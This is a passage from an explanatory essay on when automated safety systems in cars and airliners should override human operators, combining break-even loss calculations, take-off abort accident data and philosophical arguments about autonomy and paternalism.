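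r × d × C > (1 − r) × f × F

The probability of recognising that the driver is not braking applies to both sides, so it cancels. Rearranging gives

C/F > (1 − r) × f / (r × d) = (0.9999 × 0.001) / (0.0001 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5

There are about 10.5 false interventions for each justified one, so intervening is worthwhile only if a crash is more than about 10.5 times as bad as a false intervention.

Lefèvre, Bajcsy and Laugier (2013), in *Probabilistic Decision Making for Collision Avoidance Systems*, use the same rule in a form a car's computer can apply. The system intervenes when the probability of a collision exceeds F/(F + C), where F is the harm of a false intervention and C is the harm of a crash. If C is 10.5 times F, the threshold is 1/11.5, or about 9%.

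Automatic braking also has to be compared with a warning. If a warning is harmless and works 70% of the time, braking prevents only the 30% of crashes that the warning would not, but still causes all the false interventions. The ratio must then exceed 10.5/0.3, or about 35. False warnings do some harm, however, and if each is a tenth as bad as a false intervention, the required ratio falls to about 32.

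Other corrections make braking harder to justify. If half the drivers would have looked up and braked in time without help, the system prevents half as many crashes, and the ratio needed for braking to be better than doing nothing doubles from 10.5 to 21. Braking may also come too late or be too weak to prevent a crash. In simulations by Lefèvre and colleagues, the system intervened before every collision but avoided only 81% of them. That success rate alone would raise the ratio from 10.5 to about 13.

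A serious crash is surely more than 35 times as bad as a brief, harmless touch of the brakes, but some false interventions do cause harm. If 1 in 20 caused a rear-end crash as bad as the one the system is meant to prevent, a crash would be at most 20 times as bad as the average false intervention. Braking would then still be better than doing nothing, but no longer better than a warning.

### When to intervene

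The false-alarm rate depends partly on when the computer has to decide. As Jones explains in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, an earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensors may be wrong or the hazard may disappear.

Suppose the obstacle in the earlier 100 km/h braking example appears 120 metres ahead instead of 80. That leaves 65 metres, or 2.3 seconds, before the brakes must take effect. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds needs a warning within 0.8 seconds. Automatic brakes that respond in 0.4 seconds, the figure Lefèvre and colleagues use, can wait 1.9 seconds. The computer can therefore observe the obstacle for 1.1 seconds longer before braking than before warning the driver.

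Inagaki and Sheridan point out that waiting can reduce false interventions but makes a warning harder to act on. Suppose waiting cuts the false-alarm rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000 and the share of drivers who respond in time from 70% to 20%. If detection stays at 95% and late braking still prevents the crash, the break-even ratios change as follows.

| Comparison | How many times as bad a crash must be |
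|---|---|
| Early braking instead of nothing | 10.5 |
| Early braking instead of an early warning | 35 |
| Late braking instead of nothing | 2.1 |
| Late braking instead of a late warning | 2.6 |
| Late braking instead of an early warning | 7.0 |

The last row is the fairest comparison between braking and warning, because each is timed at its better moment. Even in that row, late braking has a much lower probability threshold than early braking.

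A car can also both warn and brake. Inagaki (2011), in *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, proposes layers of assistance in which the system warns first and acts only if the problem continues or little time remains. In the illustration, an early warning followed by late braking would prevent the same 94% of accidents as braking alone, with a fifth as many false interventions as early braking. The driver would still hear false warnings at the higher rate that comes with responding early.

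Lefèvre and colleagues tested whether a car can work out when to wait for more information before deciding. Every 200 milliseconds, their program estimates the expected loss from the best decision it can make now. It then predicts what the sensors might show 200 milliseconds later and estimates the expected loss from deciding with that extra information. The difference is the value of waiting. The program postpones the decision only if waiting has some value and, by its estimate, braking after the delay would be no less likely to prevent a collision.

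One simulation of a car approaching a junction where another driver might ignore a stop sign included 250 collisions and 300 cases in which the other car stopped. Postponing decisions reduced false alarms from 6.5% to 3.9% of the harmless cases (from about 20 to about 12), while the share of collisions avoided stayed at 81.2%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because these counts are small and come from one kind of junction.

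Far from the junction, the program rarely waited, because another 200 milliseconds would reveal little about whether the other driver meant to stop. It waited most often, in 36% of cases, when the cars were about four seconds from colliding. Between three seconds and two, waiting would still have provided useful information, but the program never did so, because the delay was too dangerous. All the remaining false alarms came from situations like this, in which the program could not safely wait long enough to find out that it was wrong.

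Aircraft collision avoidance systems must also determine when to instruct the pilot. TCAS, the system that calls out instructions such as "climb" in airliners, uses fixed rules. ACAS X, designed as its successor, uses a table of expected losses that engineers calculate in advance by working backwards from a possible collision. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version with two regions in which the best choice is to give no instruction. In one, another aircraft is approaching at nearly the same altitude, and it is better to wait until it is clear which will be higher. In the other, the collision is so close that neither climbing nor descending can prevent it.

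The difference in expected loss between options can be small. *Collision Avoidance System Optimization with Probabilistic Pilot Response Models* (Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer, 2011) describes a simulated encounter in which the expected loss after 19 seconds was 0.044 for an instruction to descend, 0.046 for no instruction and 0.055 for an instruction to climb. The paper's program therefore told the pilot to descend, and the aircraft passed safely. When TCAS was used instead, it gave the same instruction six seconds later, and the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

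### Errors that happen together

Inagaki and Sheridan multiply probabilities because they assume that the computer's two kinds of error are independent. In practice, a dirty camera or a software fault could cause both at once. This hardly matters in the braking example, where the computer misses 5% of dangers and 1% of failures to brake. It fails in 6% of emergencies if these errors never coincide and in 5% if they coincide as often as possible, so automatic braking prevents between 94% and 95% of accidents.

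Whether errors are independent matters much more when an intervention requires two mistakes. Suppose a driver is staying in lane and the next lane is clear. The system intervenes only if the computer wrongly infers a lane change and also wrongly classifies the next lane as unsafe. If the first error happens 5% of the time, the second happens 0.1% of the time, and the two are independent, they coincide once in 20,000 such moments. If the computer wrongly infers a lane change every time it misclassifies the lane, they coincide once in 1,000, which is 20 times as often.

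The consequences depend on the type of intervention. Inagaki and Sheridan note that drivers who aren't turning the wheel may never feel it resist if the system makes no sound. The same drivers would hear every false warning.

### Rates that change

The illustration uses one detection rate, but a real system's performance varies with what is in front of it. Heavy Duty Trucking reports on an IIHS study of more than 160,000 crashes, which found that front crash prevention reduced rear-end crash rates by 53% when the other vehicle was a car, 41% when it was a motorcycle and 38% when it was a medium or heavy truck. These are reductions in crashes, not detection rates, but they suggest that an average could hide weak performance against some vehicles.

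The response rate for warnings can also change. Jones notes that frequent unnecessary alerts reduce trust and make later alerts less effective. If false alarms lower the response rate from 70% to 40%, a warning in the braking illustration prevents 38% of accidents instead of 66%. Distrust makes automatic braking less effective only if it leads the driver to switch the system off.

Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer tested what happens when designers are wrong about how people respond. They built one version of their program assuming that pilots respond predictably to every instruction, and another assuming that a pilot who has not yet responded has a 1 in 6 chance of doing so each second. They ran both on half a million simulated encounters.

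With predictable pilots, the two versions were almost equally safe, with near-collisions in 5.8 and 5.9 encounters per 100,000. With unpredictable pilots, the rate rose to 14.0 for the version that assumed predictability but only to 7.2, about half as high, for the version that allowed for human variation. The safer version gave instructions slightly more often, in 12.9% of encounters instead of 11.5%.

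Better modelling can sometimes reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X* (2015) reports that ACAS X, which allows for sensor errors and pilots who do not respond, cuts the risk of a mid-air collision by 59% and unnecessary disruptive alerts by 25% compared with the version of TCAS then in use. These figures come from the laboratory that developed ACAS X.

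### Losses on one scale

To apply the break-even rule, designers must decide how bad a crash is compared with a false intervention, and they choose very different values. Chryssanthacopoulos and Kochenderfer assign a loss of 1 to a near-collision and 0.01 to an initial instruction, a ratio of 100. Lefèvre and colleagues let their car brake when the probability of a collision exceeds 30%, which implies that a collision is 2.3 times as bad as a false intervention.

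Lefèvre and colleagues chose the 30% threshold because it had balanced missed collisions and false alarms well in earlier tests, then set the losses to match. They did not arrive at the ratio of 2.3 by comparing harms, and hardly anyone would accept it as a moral judgement. In such cases, the ratio is a way to adjust the system's behaviour. Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson's *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* describes a similar process for ACAS X, whose designers first set the losses to improve safety and reduce alerts, then adjusted them to make the system acceptable in normal operations.

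Using a single value for every false intervention also hides large differences in harm, since braking for half a second on an empty road is a nuisance but braking hard in front of a lorry may kill someone. Transport Topics' *Collision Avoidance Systems Succeed in NHTSA Field Test* notes that false automatic braking in the NHTSA truck study was much shorter on average than other automatic braking. If the same is true of cars, many false interventions may do less harm than their number suggests. Designers could set a higher threshold for braking when another vehicle is close behind, though this would require rear-facing sensors.

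### What the driver may know

In the model, a driver who does not brake in an unsafe situation has failed to act. But the driver may have seen that the car ahead is about to turn off, or may be planning to steer around it. The driver's inaction can then be evidence that the situation is safe.

A driver's failure to brake is stronger evidence of safety if the driver is paying attention. Suppose the chance of danger is 50% based on the sensors alone. Attentive drivers don't brake in 90% of safe situations like this one, but they also don't brake in 5% of dangerous ones. When an attentive driver doesn't brake, the chance of danger therefore falls to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.90), or about 5%. A driver looking at a phone is equally unlikely to brake in either case, so the chance stays at 50%. Under the break-even rule, a crash must be at least 18 times as bad as a false intervention to justify braking for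 the attentive driver, but only at least as bad to justify it for the distracted one. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could therefore improve the decision without detecting anything new on the road.

Some later systems partly take the driver's view into account. In *A Probabilistic Framework for Decision-Making in Collision Avoidance Systems*, Brännström, Sandblom and Hammarstrand estimate how likely the driver is to accept an intervention and allow earlier action when acceptance is likely. In *Probabilistic Threat Assessment and Driver Modeling in Collision Avoidance Systems*, Sandblom and Brännström found this most useful when the driver can hardly predict what another road user will do, as when a playing child enters the road. In such cases the driver knows little that the system doesn't. But acceptance is an imperfect guide to whether an intervention is right, because a driver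 may reject a necessary one with complete confidence.

Soft protection also uses what the driver knows, because a driver who can see that the lane is clear can push through the resistance. The model assumes that drivers are equally likely to yield whether the computer is right or wrong. If they yield more often when it is right, soft protection stops fewer safe lane changes for each collision it prevents.

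### Comparing the person with the machine

Newer models account for control passing back and forth between person and machine. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include a penalty for each change of control, which reflects burdens such as the effort of turning attention back to the task. When the machine has control, the person should take over only if the expected benefit exceeds that penalty divided by the probability that the attempt succeeds, so halving the probability doubles the benefit needed.

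Banik and Hovakimyan use different rules when the person has control. The machine can take over only if both sides agree, and a person who does nothing keeps control. A driver looking at a phone would therefore stay in control even if a crash were imminent. They chose this rule to reflect the person's higher authority, so their model can find the best policy for a cooperative team but cannot show whether a machine should ever override someone.

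Sheridan and Parasuraman give a criterion for choosing between the person and the automation in *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000). It combines the rates at which each misses failures and raises false alarms, the losses from each kind of mistake, and how often failures occur. If the automation misses fewer failures but raises more false alarms, it is the better choice when the losses it prevents are greater than the losses it adds. Parasuraman and Byrne point out in *Automation and Human Performance in Aviation* (2002) that this criterion accounts for whether a decision is correct, but not whether it comes in time.

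## Who should decide to abort a take-off

If an engine fails during an airliner's take-off run, the pilots can either brake to a stop or take off on the remaining engines. Stopping is safer early in the run. Later, too little runway remains to stop, and the aircraft is fast enough to continue. The right response to the same alert therefore changes from stopping to continuing within about a second, around a speed called V1.

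### What V1 means

V1 is the highest speed at which pilots can begin to stop and still halt before the end of the runway. It is also the lowest speed at which the aircraft can lose an engine, continue, and be 35 feet up by the end of the runway. The FAA's *Takeoff Safety*, a guide for pilots, explains how one speed can mark both limits. Raising V1 increases the maximum weight at which an aircraft can continue after an engine failure, because it already has more speed, but lowers the maximum weight at which it can stop. Crews normally use the V1 at which the two weights are equal, which allows the heaviest load for that runway but leaves an aircraft at that weight no runway to spare.

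Either mistake can be fatal. A crew that loses an engine well below V1 and continues may run out of runway before the aircraft can fly. A crew that aborts above V1 may leave the runway at high speed. In one accident, the crew aborted four knots above V1 because the copilot's side window had opened. The aircraft hit a blast fence that tore open its left wing, and a fire broke out. Aborting too late has been much more common than continuing too early. The FAA guide's review found virtually no commercial flight in which the crew chose to continue and the aircraft could not complete the take-off.

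Pilots must decide whether to abort before they reach V1, so the name they often give it, "decision speed", is misleading. The official stopping distances assume that the engine fails at least one second before V1 and that the pilot takes the first stopping action at V1. Near that speed, a heavy jet travels 200 to 300 feet and gains 3 to 6 knots every second.

### One or two seconds

According to Inagaki, the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles of all the engines.

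Many pilots are slow to respond when an engine fails during take-off. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1…Why Does It (Still) Happen?* (van Es, 2010) describes a 1970 Qantas simulator study in which an engine failed without warning just before V1. Pilots took two seconds or more to call out the failure in 14% of cases, and in 35% they took at least two seconds after the call to act. The review also describes an experiment by Harris and Khan with experienced airline pilots in a simple Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots responded faster as the aircraft gained speed, but slowed again close to V1, where they had the least time.

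A burst tyre, a bird strike and an engine failure are hard to tell apart because all three can begin with a loud bang and heavy vibration. They can also occur together, since a bird or a piece of tyre may enter an engine. In 1993 a buzzard went into one engine of a Boeing 747 taking off from Frankfurt. There was a bang and the aircraft swung to the left. The captain, who had just seen two buzzards over the runway, believed that they had damaged two engines and aborted above V1. The aircraft could not stop in time, so the captain steered it onto soft ground. On another take-off from Frankfurt, a captain aborted because the vibration, which came from a tyre, was worse than any the captain had ever felt.

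Mistaking a burst tyre for an engine failure is dangerous because the pilot may abort a take-off when the aircraft could still have flown well. A failed engine reduces thrust, whereas a burst tyre usually leaves thrust intact but makes braking less effective, which makes it harder to stop after aborting.

### The accident record

By the end of 2003, western-built jets had made about 430 million take-offs, and the FAA guide estimates that crews aborted one in 3,000. It counts 97 aborts in which the aircraft ran off the runway, 57 of them accidents, with more than 400 deaths. Over three-quarters of aborts began at 80 knots or less, and these almost never caused an accident. Only about 2% began above 120 knots. If nearly all the aircraft that ran off the runway were in that 2%, this happened in about 1 in 30 high-speed aborts.

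Pilots began 55% of the 97 aborts after V1. Only about a fifth followed an engine failure or engine warning, and in roughly half, the aircraft could probably have continued safely. The guide acknowledges that this last judgement relies on hindsight.

Better training has not solved the problem. Van Es examined 135 accidents and serious incidents in which the abort began above V1, and compared those before and after the industry issued a training package in 1993. The rate of these events per take-off fell by about 25%, though improvements in engines, tyres and maintenance may have contributed. The share of aborts that were wrong in hindsight fell only from 51% to 44%.

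### How authority could shift with speed

Inagaki's analysis, in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), begins at the moment an engine-failure alert sounds. It compares the expected loss if an automated system decides with the expected loss if the pilot does. The model assumes that:

- the alert may be false
- the pilot needs time to recognise the alert, decide and act
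- the pilot may take a true alert for a false one, or the reverse
- the pilot may be unable to tell, in which case a "trustful" pilot assumes that the engine has failed and a "distrustful" pilot assumes that it is working
- a wrong or late decision causes a loss that depends on the situation.

Suppose V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains 4 knots a second, and the computer can start an abort in 0.3 seconds and the pilot in 2 seconds. These numbers are invented, but they show why the choice between pilot and computer depends on speed.

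| Speed at the alert | Computer could start to stop at | Pilot could start to stop at | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 knots | 81 knots | 88 knots | Pilot |
| 130 knots | 131 knots | 138 knots | Depends on circumstances |
| 135 knots | 136 knots | 143 knots | Depends on circumstances |
| 139 knots | Just over 140 knots | 147 knots | Computer |

At 80 knots, the pilot can take two seconds to consider whether the alert is false and still stop easily. Inagaki finds that the pilot's expected loss is never higher than the computer's in this speed range.

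If an engine fails at 139 knots, nobody can begin stopping the aircraft by V1, so the right choice is to continue. A computer can apply that rule reliably, but a pilot could hesitate, notice that the engine failed "before V1", and abort without realising that it is already too late. Inagaki therefore gives the computer authority in this case.

At 135 knots, only the computer can still abort in time. Suppose it aborts on every alert, while the pilot always continues. Continuing with a failed engine causes a loss of 1, an unnecessary abort causes a loss of 2, and correct choices cause no loss. If 90% of alerts are genuine, the computer's expected loss is 0.1 × 2, or 0.2, and the pilot's is 0.9. If only half are genuine, the computer's expected loss is 1.0 and the pilot's is 0.5. The computer's expected loss is lower only when more than two-thirds of alerts are genuine. A different runway or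 aircraft weight could change the losses, and so the threshold.

In all these ranges, the distrustful pilot has a lower expected loss than the trustful one, so a pilot who cannot tell whether the engine has failed should lean towards continuing the take-off.

At 139 knots, Inagaki has the computer override the pilot only to continue the take-off when the pilot tries to stop, which makes this a wrong-action case. The computer never aborts at that speed. Inagaki thought that no pilot would accept a computer that aborted while the pilot was trying to take off.

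Given its assumptions, the analysis proves that neither the pilot nor the computer is best at every speed. It doesn't establish how many knots below V1 authority should pass from one to the other. Calculating that would require measured losses, alert reliability and reaction times for a particular aircraft.

*Design of Human Interactions with Smart Machines* (Inagaki, 2005) treats time pressure and the operator's training as general guides to designing assistance. In an airliner, a collision-avoidance instruction comes 15 to 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest to each other, and a ground-proximity warning comes 20 to 30 seconds before a possible impact. A car's collision warning may come only a few seconds before the crash, and the driver has far less training than a pilot, so the argument for letting the machine act is stronger in the car.

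### A clearer display

Part of the pilot's difficulty comes from the wording of the alert. "Engine failure" means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, so the pilot has to consider the speed as well as the message. Inagaki's model suggests that a display reading "Go" would make the pilot as good as the computer when it is too late for either to stop. The strongest argument for computer authority therefore depends partly on a poor display. At a slightly lower speed, where only the computer can abort in time, better wording does not settle who should decide.

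*Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation* (Inagaki, Takae and Moray, 1999) describes an experiment that compared the usual "Engine failure" caution with a display that gave a "Go" or "Abort" message. The direct message worked better. Inagaki later reported that shifting authority between person and computer made decisions more accurate than improving the display did. That report does not give the size of the difference, so it cannot show whether the gain would justify taking the decision away from pilots.

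Direct advice also has a weakness that the experimenters called time-fragility. An "Abort" message that is correct when it appears may be wrong by the time the pilot has read it and reached for the throttles. The experimenters argued that this could affect pilots' trust in the system and confidence in themselves, and they proposed a display that would show that the advice is valid only for a limited time.

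Inagaki, Moray and Makoto Itoh ran a related experiment in which thirty students managed a simulated heating plant whose pipes leaked or broke. The computer's warnings were right 100%, 90% or 70% of the time, depending on the group. In one mode the computer only advised, and in the other it could send a repair crew or shut down the plant itself. There were far fewer accidents when the computer could act, but less reliable warnings led to more unnecessary shutdowns, and Inagaki concluded that people should stay in control to prevent such shutdowns. People also lost less water than the computer when the faults were small and the warnings reliable, while the computer did better with severe faults. The students were not pilots and were not running out of runway, but the results fit the model, in which the best arrangement depends on the situation.

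### What airlines do now

Airlines leave the decision with the crew but simplify it beforehand. Up to a set speed, typically 80 or 100 knots, pilots may abort for almost any fault. Training slides from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency, list only an engine failure or fire and an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly as reasons to abort above that speed. After V1, pilots should continue unless the aircraft cannot fly safely. Modern aircraft suppress many minor warnings at high speed, so crews are less tempted to stop.

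Many airlines allow only the captain to call and carry out an abort. Boeing recommended this after a simulator study found that planes stopped with the least runway left when the first officer called and carried out the abort. The study included only six such trials, with an experienced captain playing the first officer, but Boeing became more confident in the rule after an airline tested it with real crews.

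The pilot who is not flying, or an automatic voice, calls out "V1" as the aircraft reaches that speed. A pilot can still respond wrongly to the call. Masson's *Any rejected takeoff from above V1 is a potential overrun* describes a case at Gatwick on 28 June 2024 in which a first officer heard the automatic call and pulled back the thrust levers instead of moving a hand to the control column. The first officer briefly pushed the levers forward again, then aborted the take-off above V1. The aircraft stopped with about 700 metres of runway left, and there was a brake fire. The first officer could not explain the action.

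Automatic monitoring now finds some problems much earlier. Airbus' *Takeoff Surveillance & Monitoring Functions* (2019) describes a system that, from 30 knots onwards, compares the aircraft's acceleration with the expected value. If the two differ by more than 15% when the aircraft reaches 90 knots, a red warning appears, and Airbus recommends aborting. With the invented figures used above, the aircraft would still be 12.5 seconds from V1. A second function checks, as the pilots apply take-off thrust, that the aircraft is on the intended runway and has enough runway left to take off.

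The acceleration monitor is available on the A380 and A350, and the runway checks on all Airbus aircraft in production, according to Airbus' *How to make takeoff safer* (2024). Neither function stops the aircraft. They give the crew more time to respond to problems that develop gradually or exist before the take-off begins, but not to an engine that fails two seconds before V1.

### Why pilots keep the decision

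One reason is that designers cannot foresee every failure, as Billings argued. Inagaki's model deals with engine-failure alerts, but an aircraft can have working engines and still be unable to leave the ground. *Exception to the Rule* (Lacagnina, 2019) describes an airliner whose nose would not rise when the pilots tried to lift off. They rightly aborted, several seconds after V1. A computer that prevented every abort above V1 would have forced them to continue a take-off the aircraft could not make.

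Pilots can also change a plan that has stopped working. In a case from the FAA guide, one thrust lever stuck during the take-off run. The captain tried to abort but could not move that lever back to idle. The aircraft was light and accelerating quickly, so the captain added power on the other engine and took off, then later landed safely on one engine. A rule that made the first decision final could have led to a worse outcome.

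These cases do not show that pilots usually judge such situations well. "Unsafe to fly" is hard to define in advance and hard to recognise in a second or two. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a Boeing 737 first officer who aborted a take-off after V1, believing the aircraft was unsafe. The aircraft stopped 500 metres before the end of the 3,000-metre runway, with no injuries or damage. Even after a full investigation, the Dutch Safety Board neither faulted nor condoned the decision.

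Van Es found that, in the accidents and serious incidents of 1994 to 2008 in which pilots aborted above V1, 44% of the decisions to abort were wrong, 32% were right, and the rest were unclear. A computer that blocked all these aborts would have prevented the wrong ones, but it would also have forced crews to continue when stopping was the better choice. More reliable detection of engine failures would not be enough to separate the right aborts from the wrong ones, because 82% of the aborts had other causes. The computer would also have to detect burst tyres, jammed controls and wrongly loaded aircraft, and assess whether each aircraft could still fly.

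## Whether an emergency override violates a person's autonomy

Airline pilots keep the decision to abort a take-off partly because designers cannot foresee every failure. That reason would not apply to a machine that was never wrong. Some people would still object that letting it take over violates the pilot's autonomy, because they think the decision belongs to the pilot.

### What autonomy can mean

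Suppose a driver is alone on an empty road at night. The driver resolved long ago to stop whenever drowsy, but tonight keeps going to get home. The car detects the driver's drooping eyelids, slows down and parks at the roadside. Whether this violates the driver's autonomy depends on what autonomy is.

Autonomy may be the right to make the decisions that are one's own to make, well or badly. On this view, the car violated the driver's autonomy by stopping when the driver had decided to go on, however sensible it was to stop.

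Autonomy may instead mean acting on one's settled aims, the aims a person keeps over time and still accepts after thinking about them. Stopping when drowsy is one of this driver's settled aims. The car stopped when the driver was failing to, so it arguably supported the driver's autonomy.

Immanuel Kant had a more demanding idea of autonomy, in which people govern themselves by principles that their own reason gives them. Isaiah Berlin (1969), in *Two Concepts of Liberty*, explains that for Kant freedom is "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves", and that someone ruled by fear or desire is not free. The drowsy driver has given in to a desire and is not governing himself or herself well, but it does not follow that anyone else may take over. Berlin quotes Kant as writing, "Nobody may compel me to be happy in his own way." People set their own purposes, and Kant thought that pushing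 them towards someone else's degrades them, even when that purpose is kind.

### What rationality can mean

Defenders of overrides often describe the action they want to stop as irrational, and that word is just as unclear.

The simplest standard of rationality is that people choose effective means to their ends. *Artificial intelligence and human autonomy* (Fossa, 2024) takes this standard from the philosopher John Danaher, who makes it one of three conditions of autonomy, along with an adequate range of options and freedom from coercion and manipulation. An emergency brake can give drivers more effective means to their ends while briefly reducing their freedom from interference, so even someone who accepts Danaher's conditions has to weigh one against another.

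Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist, argued in the 1950s that people lack the time, information and mental capacity to find the best option. On Simon's account, rational people search until they find one that is good enough. A driver who brakes in a straight line without first comparing that with swerving can be rational in this sense, even if swerving would have been better.

Gigerenzer's work on simple rules suggests another standard, by which a rule is rational if it suits the setting where people use it. "Brake when the lights ahead come on" suits ordinary traffic. Pulling back on the controls when the nose drops suits most flying, but it is wrong in a stall.

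A driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react when only 0.9 are available is therefore not irrational by Simon's standard, just slower than the machine. This matters because some philosophers think paternalism is wrong mainly because it is insulting. *Recent Work on: Paternalism*, Jessica Begon's review of the debate, describes Jonathan Quong's view that paternalists act on a low opinion of someone's reasoning, willpower or control of their emotions. Quong does not count it as paternalism to help someone who merely lacks information through no fault of their own. Engineers who fit automatic brakes because human feet are slow express no low opinion of anyone's reasoning, but they may do so if they lock the steering because they expect drivers to panic.

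### An argument that overrides can respect autonomy

The main argument for overriding people in emergencies runs as follows:

1. Autonomy means acting on one's own settled aims.
2. A panicked or late reaction may not express those aims.
3. The machine serves them.
4. So an override need not violate the person's autonomy.

The argument works well for a driver who glances at a phone as the car ahead brakes. The driver wants to arrive unhurt, has no wish to hit the other car, and would brake if there were time. Fossa similarly counts emergency braking among technologies that can support autonomy, because it helps drivers manage their physical and psychological limits.

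The argument shows only that an override need not violate autonomy. Each premise can be false in a particular emergency, and then the argument does not support the override. It also covers only overrides made for the driver's own sake. Danger to other people is a separate reason to intervene.

### Mill's bridge

John Stuart Mill opposed almost all interference with people for their own good, but he accepted something like an emergency override. In *On Liberty* (1859), he imagines an official who sees someone about to cross a bridge known to be unsafe. There is no time to warn the person, so the official seizes them and turns them back. Mill thinks this does not really infringe the person's liberty, because "liberty consists in doing what one desires", and the person does not want to fall into the river.

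In Mill's example, the official may stop the person only if he knows that the bridge is unsafe and has no time to warn them. If harm is possible but not certain, Mill thinks the official should warn the person and then let them cross, since nobody else can judge whether their reason for crossing is worth the risk. He makes exceptions for children, people who are delirious, and people too excited or absorbed to think properly.

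Automatic braking meets Mill's condition about time but often fails the one about certainty. In the invented braking figures used earlier, only about 9% of interventions responded to a real danger. An official with that record would turn back about ten people on sound bridges for each person on a rotten one. Mill required certainty because only the person taking a risk can judge whether their motive justifies it. That reason applies less to the driver looking at a phone, who has no motive for taking the risk, but it applies fully when a driver has seen the danger and accepted it for a reason.

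### Soft and hard paternalism

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg, in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*, turned Mill's remarks into a general test. A choice is fully voluntary when the person knows all the relevant facts and is under no pressure or compulsion. Misinformation, excitement, alcohol and clouded judgement all make it less voluntary. Someone sent reeling by an explosion makes no choice at all, and Feinberg puts their movements at the bottom of the scale of voluntariness, along with the act of someone who sprinkles arsenic on scrambled eggs thinking it is salt.

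Feinberg argues that people may protect someone from choices that are substantially nonvoluntary, because such choices are "just as alien to him as the choices of someone else". They may also stop someone briefly to find out whether a choice is voluntary, but must let the person go ahead if it is. This position is called soft paternalism, and it permits interfering with people for their own good only when their choice is not informed and voluntary. Hard paternalism permits such interference even when the choice is informed and voluntary. These terms don't describe how firmly a machine resists its user, so a soft paternalist may approve of hard protection, such as half a second of automatic steering that a confused driver cannot overpower.

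An emergency system can't find out in half a second whether a driver is choosing a dangerous action voluntarily, so it has to presume that the driver isn't. Feinberg allows this kind of presumption. If a police officer sees a man about to chop off his own hand, the officer may use force at once, because almost nobody would do that voluntarily. The man can then try to show a tribunal that he is calm, competent and still wants to do it. The tribunal judges only whether the choice is really his, not whether it is wise.

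A car can follow this procedure by stepping in first, but it cannot always return the choice to the driver afterward. After an unnecessary stop, the driver can drive on, just as the walker can cross the bridge once warned. But if the car overrides a driver who had only one second to swerve, the driver cannot swerve later. An override that removes the only chance to act makes the decision for the driver, so being temporary does not make it less of an interference.

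Begon reports two further objections to soft paternalism. Few choices are fully voluntary, so a soft paternalist could justify a great deal of interference, especially if people distrust the kind of person who is choosing. Someone also has to draw a line between choices that are voluntary enough and those that are not, which in a car would be a number in the software. The philosopher Richard Arneson doubts that so much should depend on which side of that line a choice falls on.

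### The right to decide badly

The premise that autonomy means acting on settled aims leaves out the ability to choose, which Mill also valued. In *Paternalism*, an essay on Mill, Gerald Dworkin separates two of Mill's arguments. The first is that people usually know their own interests best, which is a claim about results and may be false in an emergency. The second is that being able to choose is good even when the choice is unwise, because it is part of being an independent person. If the second argument is right, a machine can serve all of a driver's aims and still deprive the driver of something valuable by taking away the choice.

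The right to decide protects decisions, and people do not decide everything they do or fail to do. A driver looking at a phone has not decided against braking, but a driver who begins to change lanes has made a decision, perhaps on bad information.

Dworkin also finds a limit to the right in Mill's own work. Mill would not let people sell themselves into slavery, since they would give up all their later freedom. Dworkin draws from this the narrow principle that paternalism can be justified when it preserves a wider range of freedom for the same person. Preventing a fatal crash certainly does that. But the principle alone would also justify a ban on mountaineering, which Dworkin does not want, so he considers how much the restriction takes away. A ban on climbing may remove something central to a person's life, whereas half a second of braking is more like a seat belt, which is a trivial burden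 and leaves driving as it was.

Sarah Conly gives the right to decide much less weight. In *Against Autonomy*, she argues that people would often better achieve their own goals if the government stopped them from acting on their decisions. Conly's summary of the book, *Against autonomy* (2013), gives the example of people who smoke while admitting that they wish they had never begun. Stopping them would be a form of hard paternalism, because a smoker may be calm and well informed. Conly would override people's choice of means but not their goals.

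On Conly's view, an override is justified if a driver chose a poor means to their own ends and forcing a better one does more good than harm, even if the driver was not panicking. This would permit many more overrides than Feinberg's test, including limits on calm drivers who overestimate their skill.

However, choosing a means often involves weighing one goal against another. A motorist may want to stay alive, arrive early and enjoy the drive, and a car that always puts survival first ranks those goals for them. Dworkin suspects that someone who knows the injury statistics and still finds fastening a seat belt too much trouble is weighing their goals irrationally. But Dworkin acknowledges that we are more reluctant to interfere when people's values seem wrong than when they have the facts wrong. The case for interfering is stronger when people fail to do what they themselves think best.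 Dworkin, for example, admits to accepting the case for seat belts but neglecting to wear one.

### Whether a fast reaction expresses a person's aims

The premise that panicked or late reactions may not express a person's settled aims is plausible for late reactions. A driver may brake, as they wanted to, but not in time. Fast reactions are harder to classify.

Some fast reactions express a person's aims very well, such as an airline pilot's practised response to an engine failure. Pilots choose to train while calm, knowing what the training is for, and their trained response carries out that choice when there is no time to make another. A machine that blocked the response merely because it was too quick to be deliberate would defeat a plan the pilot had spent years preparing.

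Panic is different because the person would usually disown the reaction afterwards. A frightened driver who lets go of the wheel and covers their eyes is in the state of excitement that Mill made an exception for. Some reactions fall between these examples because they have a sound aim but a mistaken method. The Colgan pilot who pulled back during a stall was presumably trying to keep the aircraft in the air, but pulling back worked against that aim. Feinberg's test allows interference here too, since the pilot did not choose to deepen the stall.

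Begon discusses another possibility, raised by Arneson, that a person's settled values may include a liking for impulsive decisions and a dislike of careful ones. For such a person, an impulsive act is consistent with their settled aims, and a machine that relies on signs of deliberation will classify the act wrongly. But someone who enjoys changing route suddenly can still want the brakes to work. Arneson's objection is therefore stronger against a car that interferes with every impulsive manoeuvre than against one that intervenes only when a crash is imminent.

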